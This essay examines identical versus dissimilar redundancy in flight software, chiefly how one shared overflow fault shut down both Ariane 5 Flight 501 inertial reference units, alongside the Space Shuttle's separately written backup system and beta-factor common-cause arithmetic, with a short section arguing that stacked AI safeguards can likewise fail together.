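# Identical and Dissimilar Redundant Flight Software in Ariane 5 and the Space Shuttle, and What They Show About AI Safeguards

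## Which faults redundancy can absorb

Redundancy means having more than one unit able to do a job, so that the system can keep working if one fails. An airliner, for example, carries several flight computers. Nobody can replace a failed computer during a rocket launch, so designers install the spare in advance and have it take over in a fraction of a second. How much the spare helps depends on why the first unit failed. A second computer protects well against a burnt-out chip, but it may give no protection against a mistake in the program, because it may be running the same program.

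The European launcher Ariane 5 had two inertial reference systems (SRIs), which measured the direction it was pointing and its motion. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two SRIs had identical hardware and software. On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both shut down for the same reason about 37 seconds into the flight, within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket then veered off course, broke up and exploded.

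NASA's Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft that flew from 1981 to 2011, carried five identical computers. During ascent and re-entry, four ran the Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) and the fifth ran the Backup Flight System (BFS), which was written separately. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* says the BFS was added to the original design because the tightly synchronised primary system was complex and a "generic" software error might affect all four primary computers at once. The crew could hand control to the fifth computer with a manual switch.

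### Standby units and voting units

Most redundant systems are variations on two arrangements. In a standby arrangement, one unit does the work while another waits. A hot standby is already running and up to date, so it can take over immediately. Ariane 5 used its SRIs this way. Its main computer steered by the active SRI and was designed to switch to the other if it detected that the active one had failed, provided the other was still working properly.

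A spare helps only if the system detects that the active unit has failed. A unit that goes silent or signals its own failure is easy to replace, but one that keeps sending wrong, plausible numbers is much harder to catch, and the healthy spare sits idle until the system detects the fault.

A voting arrangement avoids this problem by running the same computation on several units at the same time and comparing the results. With three units, two that agree outvote a third that differs, and the system doesn't need the right answer in advance. Two units are too few for a vote, because a mismatch shows that one is wrong but not which one. *Statistical Software Engineering* (National Academies, 1996) reports that the Shuttle's four primary computers checked every 3 to 4 milliseconds that they were synchronized and receiving the same input. If one dropped out, the remaining three could still outvote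 a faulty one.

Voting detects differences between outputs, though, and copies of one program working on the same inputs produce the same output, whether it is right or wrong. A standby copy does not help either, because it repeats the mistake when it takes over.

### Random faults and design faults

A random fault is a physical breakdown that occurs by chance in one unit, such as a failed component. A design fault is a mistake in the specification or the program, so every copy contains it. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, explain that hardware wears out, breaks, or is damaged by its surroundings, whereas software's faults are present throughout its life. A program only seems to fail at random because its inputs vary, and a faulty line does no harm until it receives an input it handles wrongly. Avižienis,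 Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call the fault "dormant" until then.

Suppose two computers run the same clock program, which treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. If one computer's power supply burns out in 2050, the other keeps time, so the pair has absorbed a random fault. But the program's rule fails in 2100, which is not a leap year. On 1 March 2100 both computers will show 29 February, and comparing them will not reveal the error because they will agree.

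That pair is an example of identical redundancy, in which the units are copies of one design and run the same software. Dissimilar redundancy, also called design diversity, uses units whose design or software was made separately. If another team that knew the full calendar rule had built one of the clocks, the two displays would differ on 1 March 2100. Users would then know that something was wrong, though they would still have to decide which clock to believe. But a second team might make the same mistake, since it is an easy one to make, and experiments are needed to measure how often separately written programs fail together.

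Avižienis and colleagues consider units of identical design suitable for tolerating physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Design faults that recur whenever the same conditions recur call for separate designs. They add that many of the faults left in big programs are "elusive", meaning that they depend on a rare combination of inputs and internal state. Identical units can cope with these faults, because a computer that goes back to an earlier saved state and tries again may well avoid them. Ariane 5's fault was repeatable, and investigators reproduced it in simulation. The Inquiry Board concluded that the error "was not due to random failure but a design error", and it criticised the whole programme for a bias towards guarding against random failures.

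### Common-mode failure and the beta factor

A common-mode failure is the failure of several redundant units from one shared cause. Reliability engineers more often call this a "common cause failure", which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, Rausand splits the shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why the others failed too. Rausand says that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff or location.

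One of Rausand's examples is a pair of pressure sensors meant to detect dangerously high pressure in a plant. Each can fail by itself, but both can also fail together if solids plug the one pipe connection that feeds them or if someone calibrates them both wrongly. A third sensor on the same connection would fail with them. Neither cause involves software, so a common-mode failure does not have to come from a design fault. The failures also do not have to happen at the same time. Damp air in a room full of gas detectors makes all of them more likely to fail, but the failures may come far apart, which leaves time for a repair. Two copies of a program reading the same inputs would fail at the same time, leaving no time for a repair.

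The cost of a shared cause is easy to calculate. Take two units, each of which fails with probability 1 in 1,000 during a flight. If the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails, the probability of losing both is the product:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in 1,000,000.

If a tenth of each unit's failures come from a cause that strikes both units together, that shared cause has probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The other nine tenths are still independent, and they contribute 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081. The probability that both units fail is therefore 0.00010081, or about 1 in 10,000. That is about a hundred times higher than if all failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for more than 99 per cent of it.

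This way of counting is called the beta-factor model. Beta is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, here 0.1. For two units that each fail with probability *p*, the probability of losing both is roughly β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)². Adding a third unit brings out how much depends on beta:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
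|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| One tenth | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The third unit lowers the probability of failure by a factor of a thousand in the top row, but barely changes it in the middle row. Shared failures also limit voting. A voting set of three fails when any two of its members fail. There are three possible pairs, so the formula in Butler and Finelli gives a failure probability of about 3*p*² for independent units, or 3 in 1,000,000 here. With a tenth of the failures shared, the probability is again about 1 in 10,000.

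A tenth is a realistic value. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones, 2025), a NASA conference paper, gives it as the typical share of failures that have a common cause. Jones adds that no amount of redundancy can reduce the total probability of failure below that of the common cause, so using more than two or three identical units usually gains little. Other estimates are lower. According to Rausand, a checklist of about 40 questions in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives a beta of 0.5 to 5 per cent for the computing part of a safety system and 1 to 10 per cent for its sensors and the devices that carry out its commands. Even at 0.5 per cent, the two units in the example would fail together about 6 times in 1,000,000, six times as often as if their failures were independent.

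The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, so it cannot represent a cause that disables two units of three. Rausand also points out that it holds the total failure rate constant, so, oddly, work to reduce shared failures appears in the model as an increase in independent ones. A single average beta also hides the difference between kinds of fault. When identical programs receive identical inputs, a repeatable design fault that stops one will stop the other, so the bottom row of the table applies to that fault.

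Butler and Finelli think it reasonable to assume that hardware faults are independent when the redundant units sit in separate cases with separate power supplies, electrically isolated from each other and shielded from their surroundings. Programming errors, they observe, come from human reasoning, so separating the units physically does not protect against them.

### Where a design fault gets in

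A design fault can enter through the specification, the program itself, or the data and tests that engineers use to check it. Flight 501 had faults in all three. The specification for the SRI left out Ariane 5's trajectory, the program contained an unprotected number conversion, and nobody tested the unit on the new trajectory. The Inquiry Board gave the gap in the specification as the main reason for the missing test.

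Specification faults are hard for dissimilar redundancy to absorb because separate teams usually work from the same document. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) surveyed experiments in which several teams each wrote a program to one specification, and found that the specification was the major cause of the faults the programs had in common. In one of these, the KFK experiment on software to shut down a nuclear reactor, 12 of 104 faults came from the specification. Testing removed only 2 of those 12 but 84 of the other 92, so specification faults made up 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. This is roughly what one would expect, since tests based on a document tend to miss what it leaves out.

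Separate teams can still give some protection here. Bishop also describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a simple reactor protection program. Every fault found by running the versions against each other came from an omission or an ambiguity in the requirements. Five of those faults appeared in only one version and two appeared in a pair of versions, because the programmers had read the unclear passages differently. One team may read an ambiguous requirement correctly even when another misreads it, but this protection is much weaker when the requirement is clear and wrong.

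A second team has the best chance of helping with faults in the program itself, because it writes that part afresh. Whether the checking is also independent is easier to overlook. In *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, Chevers recounts how the BFS team saved money by reusing whatever data it could from the primary system. In one test case the two programs' results matched very closely, which was falsely reassuring because both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but the team afterwards spot-checked more cases and did some analysis of its own.

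### The same question about AI safeguards

Developers of AI systems also stack protections. An AI safeguard is a mechanism meant to prevent or catch harmful AI behaviour, such as safety training, a classifier that screens outputs, or a second model that monitors the first. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) notes that OpenAI lists "defense in depth" among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind cites it as a protection against misuse. The term means using several layers so that some can fail without disaster. The paper includes a calculation much like the one above: ten techniques that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and one time in ten if they always fail under the same conditions. Safeguards may share code, training data or a parent model, and any of these could be a coupling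 factor.

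## How two identical units failed together on Ariane 5 Flight 501

Ariane 5's two SRIs ran the same program, and this was the coupling factor between them. Neither unit had a broken part on 4 June 1996. Each stopped because the program could not store a number that the new rocket's flight produced, and because the specification required an SRI to shut down after any such error. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board reconstructed the sequence from data radioed from the rocket, the program's code and the memories of both SRIs, which were recovered from the debris. The second unit's memory was especially useful because the rocket could transmit failure details only from the first unit to fail.

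### The two SRIs and the on-board computer

Ariane 5's SRIs worked without any outside signal. Each contained laser gyros to sense rotation, accelerometers to sense changes in speed, and a computer that turned their readings into angles and velocities. An SRI tracked the rocket's orientation by adding each new rotation to the last known orientation. If its computer stopped in mid-flight, it lost track, and the Board considered a restart unfeasible because the orientation would be too difficult to recalculate.

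The SRIs sent their results to the on-board computer (OBC) over a databus, a shared line for digital messages. The OBC ran the flight program and steered the rocket by swivelling the nozzles of its two solid boosters and its main engine, the Vulcain. Ariane 5 also carried two OBCs and duplicates of several other units in the flight control system.

On Flight 501, SRI 2 was the active unit and SRI 1 was the hot standby, so SRI 1 was running the same program as SRI 2, on almost the same inputs and at almost the same time.

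### Why the alignment function was still running

Before launch, an SRI has to establish which way is down and which way is north. The alignment function did this from measurements of gravity and the Earth's rotation, and it assumed that the rocket was standing still at a known place. To indicate how precise the alignment was, it calculated the horizontal bias (BH), a number related to the horizontal velocity that the sensors registered. A rocket on its pad has no horizontal velocity, so any that the sensors register there suggests an error. In flight the velocity is real, but the alignment function still treats it as sensor error, so its results are meaningless.

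The function nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement that was more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the SRIs entered flight mode 9 seconds before the planned launch, and 5 seconds before launch the countdown started events that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, they wanted to be able to resume it quickly, because realigning the SRIs took 45 minutes or more and might have made them miss a short launch window. Engineers therefore kept the alignment function running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control. According to the Board, launch teams used the feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

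Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. The programme kept it so that the two rockets' software would stay the same. The Board presumed that nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 seconds before H0, the moment of main engine ignition. Lift-off came 7.5 seconds after H0, when the boosters lit, according to *Flight 501 failure* (1996), a notice the European Space Agency issued two days after the accident. The 50 seconds would have run out 47 seconds after H0, about 40 seconds into the flight.

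Ladkin (2005), in *Ariane notes*, a commentary on a 2005 paper by Board member Colin O'Halloran, explains that the error arose in a separate "quick alignment function" that dated from an earlier SRI with mechanical gyros. Engineers later switched to laser gyros to reduce the chance of random faults, and rewrote the function in the programming language Ada. The Board's best guess was that the step that failed had made sense only for the mechanical gyros, in which case neither Ariane 4 nor Ariane 5 needed it.

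The Board found the Ariane 5 SRI practically the same as one then flying on Ariane 4, particularly in its software, so Ariane 5 reused a working program along with the requirements behind it. Ladkin concludes that the project had reused old requirements, not old software, which describes the move from mechanical to laser gyros well but leaves out the reused program.

### How the number overflowed

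The program calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. A floating-point number has digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation, so it can represent very large values. A 16-bit signed integer has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, from −32,768 to 32,767.

The largest value that fits is 32,767, which in binary is a zero followed by fifteen ones. Adding one gives a one followed by fifteen zeros, which represents −32,768 in this format. When BH grew too large to convert, the SRI's processor reported an "operand error", a type of exception. An exception is a signal that the program has hit a condition it cannot handle in the normal way.

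Programmers usually prevent such an overflow by checking the number first. *Bogues de logiciel et bogues de management* (palm123, 2020) reproduces an extract from the SRI's code that contains conversions with and without this check. For the vertical bias, the program first put the value into a larger, 32-bit integer and compared it with the limits. It stored anything above 32,767 as 32,767 and anything below −32,768 as −32,768. The program converted the horizontal bias, BH, directly. In another pair of variables in the extract, only one has limits. The same check on BH would have held it at 32,767 during the flight, which would have been wrong but harmless because the alignment results had no use after lift-off.

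On Ariane 4, BH could not reach the limit during the 40 seconds in which the function ran. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. The Board's report gives no values for BH, but an invented example with steady growth, at a rate chosen to match the timing of the accident, shows the effect:

- On Ariane 4, BH grows by 225 a second. It stands at 9,000 when the function stops after 40 seconds, and would have needed more than two minutes to pass 32,767.
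- On Ariane 5, BH grows by 1,125 a second. It passes 32,767 about 29 seconds after lift-off, while the function still has some 10 seconds to run.

### Why this conversion had no protection

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables whose conversion might cause an operand error. However, protecting a variable takes processor time, and the project had set a maximum workload of 80 per cent for the SRI's computer. The engineers protected four of the variables and left three unprotected, including BH.

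They reasoned that the three unprotected variables were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of BH on Ariane 4, but the Board found that nobody had fully worked out which values BH might take if the function ran after lift-off. It also found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect and had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements. The source code did not refer directly to a justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

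In *Logiciels : comment chasser les bugs ?*, a talk at a Paris management seminar four months after the accident, Berry (1996) found the trade-off odd because the project could have saved more processor time by removing the useless code than by leaving out protection. The 80 per cent target explains why someone had to choose which variables to protect, but not why the function was still in the software.

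### From the first shutdown to the break-up

The times in this table count from H0. The last row gives the moment at which the alignment function would have stopped by itself.

| Seconds after H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode and the alignment function's 50 seconds begin |
| 0 | The main engine ignites |
| 7.5 | The boosters ignite and the rocket lifts off |
| 36.7 | The standby, SRI 1, stops |
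| about 36.75 | The active unit, SRI 2, stops |
| 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Scheduled end of the alignment function |

According to ESA, the rocket was about 3,500 metres up and travelling at 857 kilometres an hour when the SRIs stopped. The standby, SRI 1, failed about 0.05 seconds before the active unit, SRI 2. Each SRI had its own sensors, so a small difference in timing is unsurprising. When SRI 2 declared its failure, the OBC could not switch to SRI 1, which had stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle. The order made almost no difference to the outcome, because if SRI 2 had failed first, SRI 1 would have kept working for only about another 0.05 seconds.

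When SRI 2 failed, it put a diagnostic bit pattern on the databus, and the OBC read this as flight data. Read that way, the pattern meant that the rocket had swung far off course, although it was flying normally. The OBC ordered a large correction, which turned the booster nozzles, and slightly later the main engine's nozzle, as far as they would go.

The rocket veered until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic loads tore the boosters from the main stage, and the broken links between them triggered the self-destruct system, as designed. The rocket exploded about 4 kilometres up and a kilometre from the launch pad. The explosion destroyed four Cluster satellites, which ESA had built to study how the Sun affects the Earth's surroundings. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) puts the loss at about 1.9 billion French francs, or 370 million US dollars, and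 a year's delay to the programme.

Le Lann, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, traces the behaviour of the SRIs and the OBC to two unwritten assumptions, that a failed SRI would send nothing and that at most one SRI would fail. SRI 2 instead sent error messages, and the OBC had no separate task to receive them and keep them apart from measurements. Le Lann regards this as a serious flaw that could endanger a later flight, but accepts that correcting it would not have saved this one, because the OBC would still have had no attitude data if both SRIs had sent nothing. The whole arrangement depended on the second assumption, that at most one SRI would fail.

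### Why a software error switched off two healthy units

The overflow occurred in a useless calculation and did not have to end the flight. The rest of the SRI was working, and its computer could have kept supplying its best estimate of the rocket's attitude. But the specification required an SRI, after any exception, to report the failure on the databus, store the details in permanent memory, and shut down its processor. The Board judged that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal".

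The rule makes sense for random hardware faults. A processor with a failing component may produce nonsense, so it is safer to take the whole unit out of service, and the other SRI is very unlikely to fail in the same few minutes. Berry says the space business accepts as a law that a breakdown is not serious as long as the system detects it. He calls this law perfectly rational in mechanical engineering, because detection allows a backup to take over.

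The program also treated its own errors as hardware faults. Welcome to the Jungle's *The Ariane 5 Failure* quotes an investigator who had analysed the source and machine code and explained that the overflow only set a marker in the processor, which was harmless by itself. Later code checked the marker, treated it as evidence of a hardware fault and sent the diagnostic message. The SRI therefore detected its error and handled it as programmed. That response was designed for a broken unit with a working one beside it, but on Flight 501 both units had sound hardware and the same software mistake.

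The Board attributed the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme "of only addressing random hardware failures". The SRI's supplier had only followed the specification, which reflected the view that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault. The Board had reason to believe that this view extended to other areas of Ariane 5's software. It argued that engineers should instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods can demonstrate that it is correct. ESA later promised changes to the SRI, including an end to the processor shutdown.

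More SRIs of the same kind would not have prevented the failure, as Le Lann accepts. Berry points out that the error was deterministic, so a hundred such rockets would all have exploded at the same place.

Le Lann disagrees with the Board's description of the fault as specification and design errors in the SRI's software. He argues that the programmers correctly implemented what they were given and could not be expected to know the new rocket's horizontal velocity. In his view, the people responsible for the whole system should have supplied the range of BH. He adds that if the same conversion had been built as an electronic circuit with the same 16-bit result, it would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have had to call it a hardware design error.

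The thought experiment is useful because it separates the design fault from the medium in which it was implemented. It is less damaging to the Board's account than Le Lann suggests, since the Board also identified the missing trajectory data and the agreement to leave them out. The dispute is mainly about which engineers were responsible. On either account, the two SRIs shared the fault before launch.

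### Why the ground tests did not find it

The supplier rigorously tested the SRI under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but never tested it with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory. A laboratory cannot reproduce the acceleration of a launch, so engineers could not test the SRI as a sealed unit under flight conditions. But they could have put it on a turntable to imitate the rocket's rotation and fed it artificial accelerometer signals that matched the predicted flight. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

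The other main opportunity came at the Functional Simulation Facility, where engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights. In a closed-loop test, the computer's steering commands move a simulated rocket, and the rocket's motion determines the next sensor readings. These simulations used much of the real flight equipment, but software models replaced the two SRIs. Engineers used the actual SRI only in some open-loop tests, which lacked that feedback and apparently checked only its electrical connections and basic communication with the OBC.

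The original plan had been to include the real SRIs. One method was to mount them on a moving table, which would turn the gyros, and to replace only the accelerometer signals with simulated ones. A cheaper method replaced both sets of signals. Either would have run the SRI's complete program on its own computer. The project chose the cheaper one, then reversed the decision in 1992 and used models instead, for four reasons:

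- The SRI should already count as fully qualified from the tests on it as a single unit.
- The OBC's navigation depended on very precise SRI measurements, and the electronics that generated the test signals could not match that precision.
- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility's simulation in steps of 6, which made them harder to connect and might have reduced the precision further.
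- Engineers could simulate an SRI's failures only with a model, not with real equipment.

The reasons the Board recorded for leaving out the SRIs do not include cost, although Berry supposed that the programme skipped tests with the real trajectory because of their cost.

The last of the four arguments is reasonable, but a model contains only the failures that its makers put into it. The simulations did include equipment failures, to check that the flight control system could isolate them and recover. However, ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996), an official summary of the Board's findings, confirms that they did not take the alignment function into account, so no simulated flight could have made BH overflow. The tests could therefore show that the system coped with the loss of one SRI without showing that both would fail together.

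The Board accepted that the four arguments were technically valid, but objected that a system test should also check whether the whole system works in its new role. The Board thought it was risky to treat the SRI as proven just because it had passed its own tests or flown on Ariane 4. It would have preferred a less accurate simulation that included the real units, since engineers could demonstrate guidance precision by analysis and computer simulation.

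Design reviews involved all the major partners and outside experts, but the reviewers did not fully analyse the limits of the SRI's software or realise that the tests were too narrow to reveal them. Investigators later reproduced the failure in simulation by running that software with the trajectory Flight 501 had flown.

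## Whether separately written software would have saved Flight 501

Teachers and engineers often cite Flight 501 as an argument for dissimilar redundancy. According to *The Ariane 5 launcher accident*, a case study for software engineering courses, the accident "highlights the need for diversity as well as redundancy". Le Lann is stricter, holding that engineers may rely on copies of one design only if they have proved that its requirements, design and sizing contain no faults, and must otherwise use separate designs. Ariane 5 had no such proof, so he lists the use of two identical SRIs as a fault in its own right.

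Two copies of the program could not have survived the flight, but a separately written program might not have either. Suppose SRI 2 had flown with its actual program and SRI 1 with one that another team had written from the same documents for the same kind of computer. The on-board computer (OBC) would have switched to SRI 1 when SRI 2 failed, so the flight would have continued unless the second program also stopped. Four decisions led to the shutdown, and the second team would have inherited three of them.

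### Three decisions in the documents

The second team would have received the same old Ariane 4 requirement for alignment, and by following it would also have written a function that kept running after lift-off. Le Lann argues in *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5* that only an engineer who knew Ariane 5's technology could tell that the function was useless after lift-off. The title refers to an imaginary rocket with Ariane 5's technology and Ariane 4's need for alignment in flight. Le Lann allows that a programmer might have asked when the function should be off, but only "with luck". A second team would have provided another chance for someone to ask, but the people answering would have been those who had kept the function.

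The second team would also have lacked Ariane 5's trajectory, because the partners had agreed to leave it out of the SRI's specification. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, calls this a "very strange decision" and notes that the Inquiry Board gave no reason for it. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, infers that the partners believed the two rockets' flights were not significantly different. He wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, and he doubts that a reviewer would have spent much time questioning a decision all the partners accepted. A second programming team would have had no better reason to question it.

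The system specification also required an SRI to stop its processor after any exception. The first supplier followed this rule and a second would have had to do the same, so a second program could have survived only by not raising an exception.

### The unprotected conversion

The second team could have handled the horizontal bias, BH, differently. It might have measured the precision of the alignment another way, stored BH as a 32-bit integer, which can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, or kept the 16-bit format and capped BH at that format's limit, as the actual program did with the vertical bias.

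However, the programmers may not have been free to choose the format. Garlington notes that flight programs commonly convert values to 16 bits to send them over a 16-bit databus, and he thinks BH was probably converted for this reason. If so, a document describing the databus messages might have fixed the format for both teams. But the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board refers to restrictions on the SRI's use that "emerge from the chosen implementation", which suggests that the format was an implementation choice.

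The second team would also have faced some of the same pressures. Its program would have had to run on the same computer within the same 80 per cent workload limit, unless the project relaxed the limit. The partners who had approved the first team's list of protected variables would presumably have reviewed the second team's too, and Ariane 4's experience would have reassured everyone that BH had a large margin.

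If BH grew in step with horizontal velocity, that margin would have had to cover about five times Ariane 4's highest value. In the invented example used earlier, BH reached 9,000 on Ariane 4, and the limit of 32,767 was 3.6 times as high. On Ariane 5, BH would have reached 45,000 by the time the function stopped. A format with a slightly higher limit would only have delayed the overflow by a few seconds, and the rocket would still have been lost.

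The possible outcomes for the second program are these:

| What the second program does with BH in flight | What happens to its SRI |
|---|---|
| Does not calculate it, because the team measures alignment precision another way | Keeps working, and the flight continues |
| Stores it in a much larger format, or holds it at the limit | Keeps working, and the flight continues |
| Overflows and raises an exception | Shuts down as specified, and the rocket is lost |
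| Overflows without raising an exception | Keeps working with a wrong value of BH, and the flight continues |

The last outcome is possible because an overflow does not always raise an exception. Garlington explains that if programmers turn off the language's built-in checks, the result depends on the hardware. The specification required a shutdown only when the SRI detected an exception, and nothing in flight depended on BH. A program with poorer error detection could therefore have saved the rocket.

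A second program might well have saved Flight 501, but only if the second team had handled the variable BH differently. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely that was. The first team protected four of the seven variables at risk, so protection was normal practice, but it left BH unprotected for reasons that the second team might have found equally convincing.

### Diversity of program and diversity of specification

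Whether separately written software would have saved Flight 501 depends on what the second team would have been given. In program diversity, separate teams write programs from the same specification. In specification diversity, the teams also work out separately what the program should do, starting from the needs of the mission.

A second specification for the SRI would have had a much better chance of saving the flight. The engineers writing it would have started from Ariane 5's launch sequence, which gave no reason to keep aligning the SRI after lift-off. They would also have needed the new trajectory to work out which velocities the unit had to measure. Either step could have kept BH from overflowing in the second program.

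Even so, the shutdown rule might have appeared in both specifications. Separate authors within the Ariane programme could easily have shared its assumption that exceptions come from broken hardware. Outside authors would have been less likely to share it, but would have known less about the rocket.

A second specification could also have helped without a second program. If engineers had compared the two specifications, they would have found that one required alignment in flight and the other did not, and they could have corrected the existing program. The Board identified an even easier check. The SRI's specification did not state the limits that resulted from how the supplier had built the unit. If it had stated the limit on horizontal velocity, someone could have seen that Ariane 5's trajectory exceeded that limit.

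### The simulated SRIs

In the ground tests, the software modules that stood in for the SRIs took part in many simulated flights along Ariane 5's trajectory without an overflow, which might seem to show that a second SRI program would have worked.

It shows only that software can supply the OBC with the attitude and velocity data it expects throughout an Ariane 5 flight without calculating BH. The modules reproduced the SRI's output but were not a second version of its program. They left out the alignment function, so they never performed the conversion that failed. They also did not have to meet the flight unit's limit on processor workload. A team writing a second version would have had to include everything in the specification.

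If SRI 1 had carried a different program, the closed-loop tests would still have used modules in place of the real SRIs, and engineers would have learned nothing about how either program behaved on the new trajectory. If they had run both real programs on that trajectory, a shutdown in one but not the other would have exposed the fault before launch, but so would a test of the existing program alone.

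### What the Board recommended

None of the Board's 14 recommendations calls for a second, separately written program. Six of them bear on the question:

- **R1:** Switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it.
- **R3:** Do not allow any sensor, including the SRI, to stop sending its best available data.
- **R5:** Review all flight software, identify its unstated assumptions about the values it will receive, and check the range of its variables.
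- **R6:** Where technically feasible, consider confining an exception to the task in which it occurs, and devise backup capabilities.
- **R8:** Reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account, particularly single-point failures.
- **R10:** Include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements.

R1 alone would have saved the flight, because the program would not have been calculating BH. R3 would have kept both SRIs sending data after the overflow. Confining the exception, as R6 suggests, would have stopped only the useless alignment task. R5 and R10 would have given engineers the information they needed to find the fault before launch. R8 would have led engineers to count the SRIs' shared program as a single point of failure.

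Of the remaining recommendations, R2 and R11 call for more realistic and more complete tests. R4, R9, R12 and R13 deal with software qualification, outside reviewers and the documents that justify design choices. R7 calls for more data from failed equipment, and R14 calls for clearer authority among the partners.

The "backup capabilities" in R6 could include a second program, but the Board does not mention one. It wrote that losing a software function was hazardous because both SRIs ran the same program, and its remedy was to keep the processor running. This omission is only weak evidence that the Board thought a second program unnecessary, because the Board did not weigh the option in its published report. It also wanted most of its measures in place before the next flight, which would have left little time to write and test a new SRI program.

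ESA and the French space agency CNES accepted all the recommendations, according to ESA's *Qualification of Ariane-5 plan of action for a resumption of flights* (1996). *Ariane-5*, an article by De Dalmau and Gigou of ESA's Ariane department, describes the changes to the SRI. Engineers removed alignment and other unused functions from the flight phase, and changed exception handling so that exceptions would not stop the processor. If the processor did stop, the unit would hold its outputs at their last valid values. Engineers also added equipment to the simulation facility so they could test a real SRI processor and put the gyros on a turntable.

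The plan included a review of double failures, where both units of a pair fail, to see whether the rocket could continue in a degraded mode. This addressed the assumption that only one SRI would fail. But de Dalmau and Gigou write that the accident did not call the overall architecture into question, and their list of changes does not include a second SRI program. The next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503, flew with alignment switched off after lift-off, and Le Lann counts both as successes.

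The cheaper remedies undermine the claim that Flight 501 was lost because it lacked dissimilar software. They are a weaker argument against dissimilar software in general, because several of them work only if engineers know which fault to look for, and a second program is mainly meant to protect against faults they have not found. Keeping the processor running also protects against some unknown faults, but only those that raise an exception. If the shared program calculated a plausible but wrong attitude, both SRIs would still send it.

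### The dispute over the root cause

Engineers and researchers drew different lessons from the Board's report. In *Ariane 5*, Nuseibeh (1997) collected explanations that attributed the failure to programming, design, requirements, testing or project management. He judged all of them valid and added poor risk management as another cause. He argued that leaving BH unprotected was the right decision when the engineers made it, but that it became wrong when the requirements changed, and nobody reviewed it.

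Le Lann traces the failure to system engineering, the work of dividing a system into parts and specifying what each part must do. In his view, the error was that nobody recorded that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off, and the overflow was only a consequence. He adds that the flight would have failed in the same way even if engineers had proved every part correct against its specification.

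This last claim fits poorly with his call for separate designs, because if every correct program would have failed, a second one would have failed too. But Le Lann also says that the programmers never received a specification of how much memory BH needed, so a team could have followed the specifications they had and still chosen a larger size. He makes a strong case that system engineering was to blame for the alignment requirement and the missing trajectory, but he does not show that every program written from those specifications would have overflowed.

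In *Design by Contract*, Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) call the accident a "reuse specification error". In the method they describe, each piece of software states what its inputs must satisfy and what it will deliver in return. They give an example in Eiffel, a programming language that Meyer designed. The routine that converts BH begins with the condition that BH must not exceed a stated maximum, so anyone reusing the routine on a new rocket would have to check that the rocket met the condition. Jézéquel and Meyer think the method would "probably" have prevented the crash, mainly because quality-control staff would have checked these conditions systematically.

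Garlington finds faults in the example. Its condition applies to a number that is already an integer, but the SRI failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer. It also sets no lower limit, although a large negative value would have overflowed too. More broadly, he objects that the developers considered an overflow improbable, so they might not have written the condition, and that the SRI's supplier did not have the trajectory needed to check it. He thinks testing the whole system was the more reliable remedy and required no new language.

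Jézéquel replied that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent the accident, and that the essential step was to check a component's specification before reusing it. Robert Dewar, one of several engineers whose comments he published with the reply, agreed that clear interface requirements were valuable but found the claim for Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since no language can force people to do things right.

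Jézéquel's narrower claim holds up against most of Garlington's criticism. Even if the SRI's supplier did not know the rocket's trajectory, the engineers responsible for the whole rocket did, and they could have compared it with a limit written in a contract. A contract, like a second specification, helps only if someone makes that comparison. Garlington accepts that a reviewer from the main contractor would have been better placed to make it, but points out that the main contractor had helped decide to omit the trajectory.

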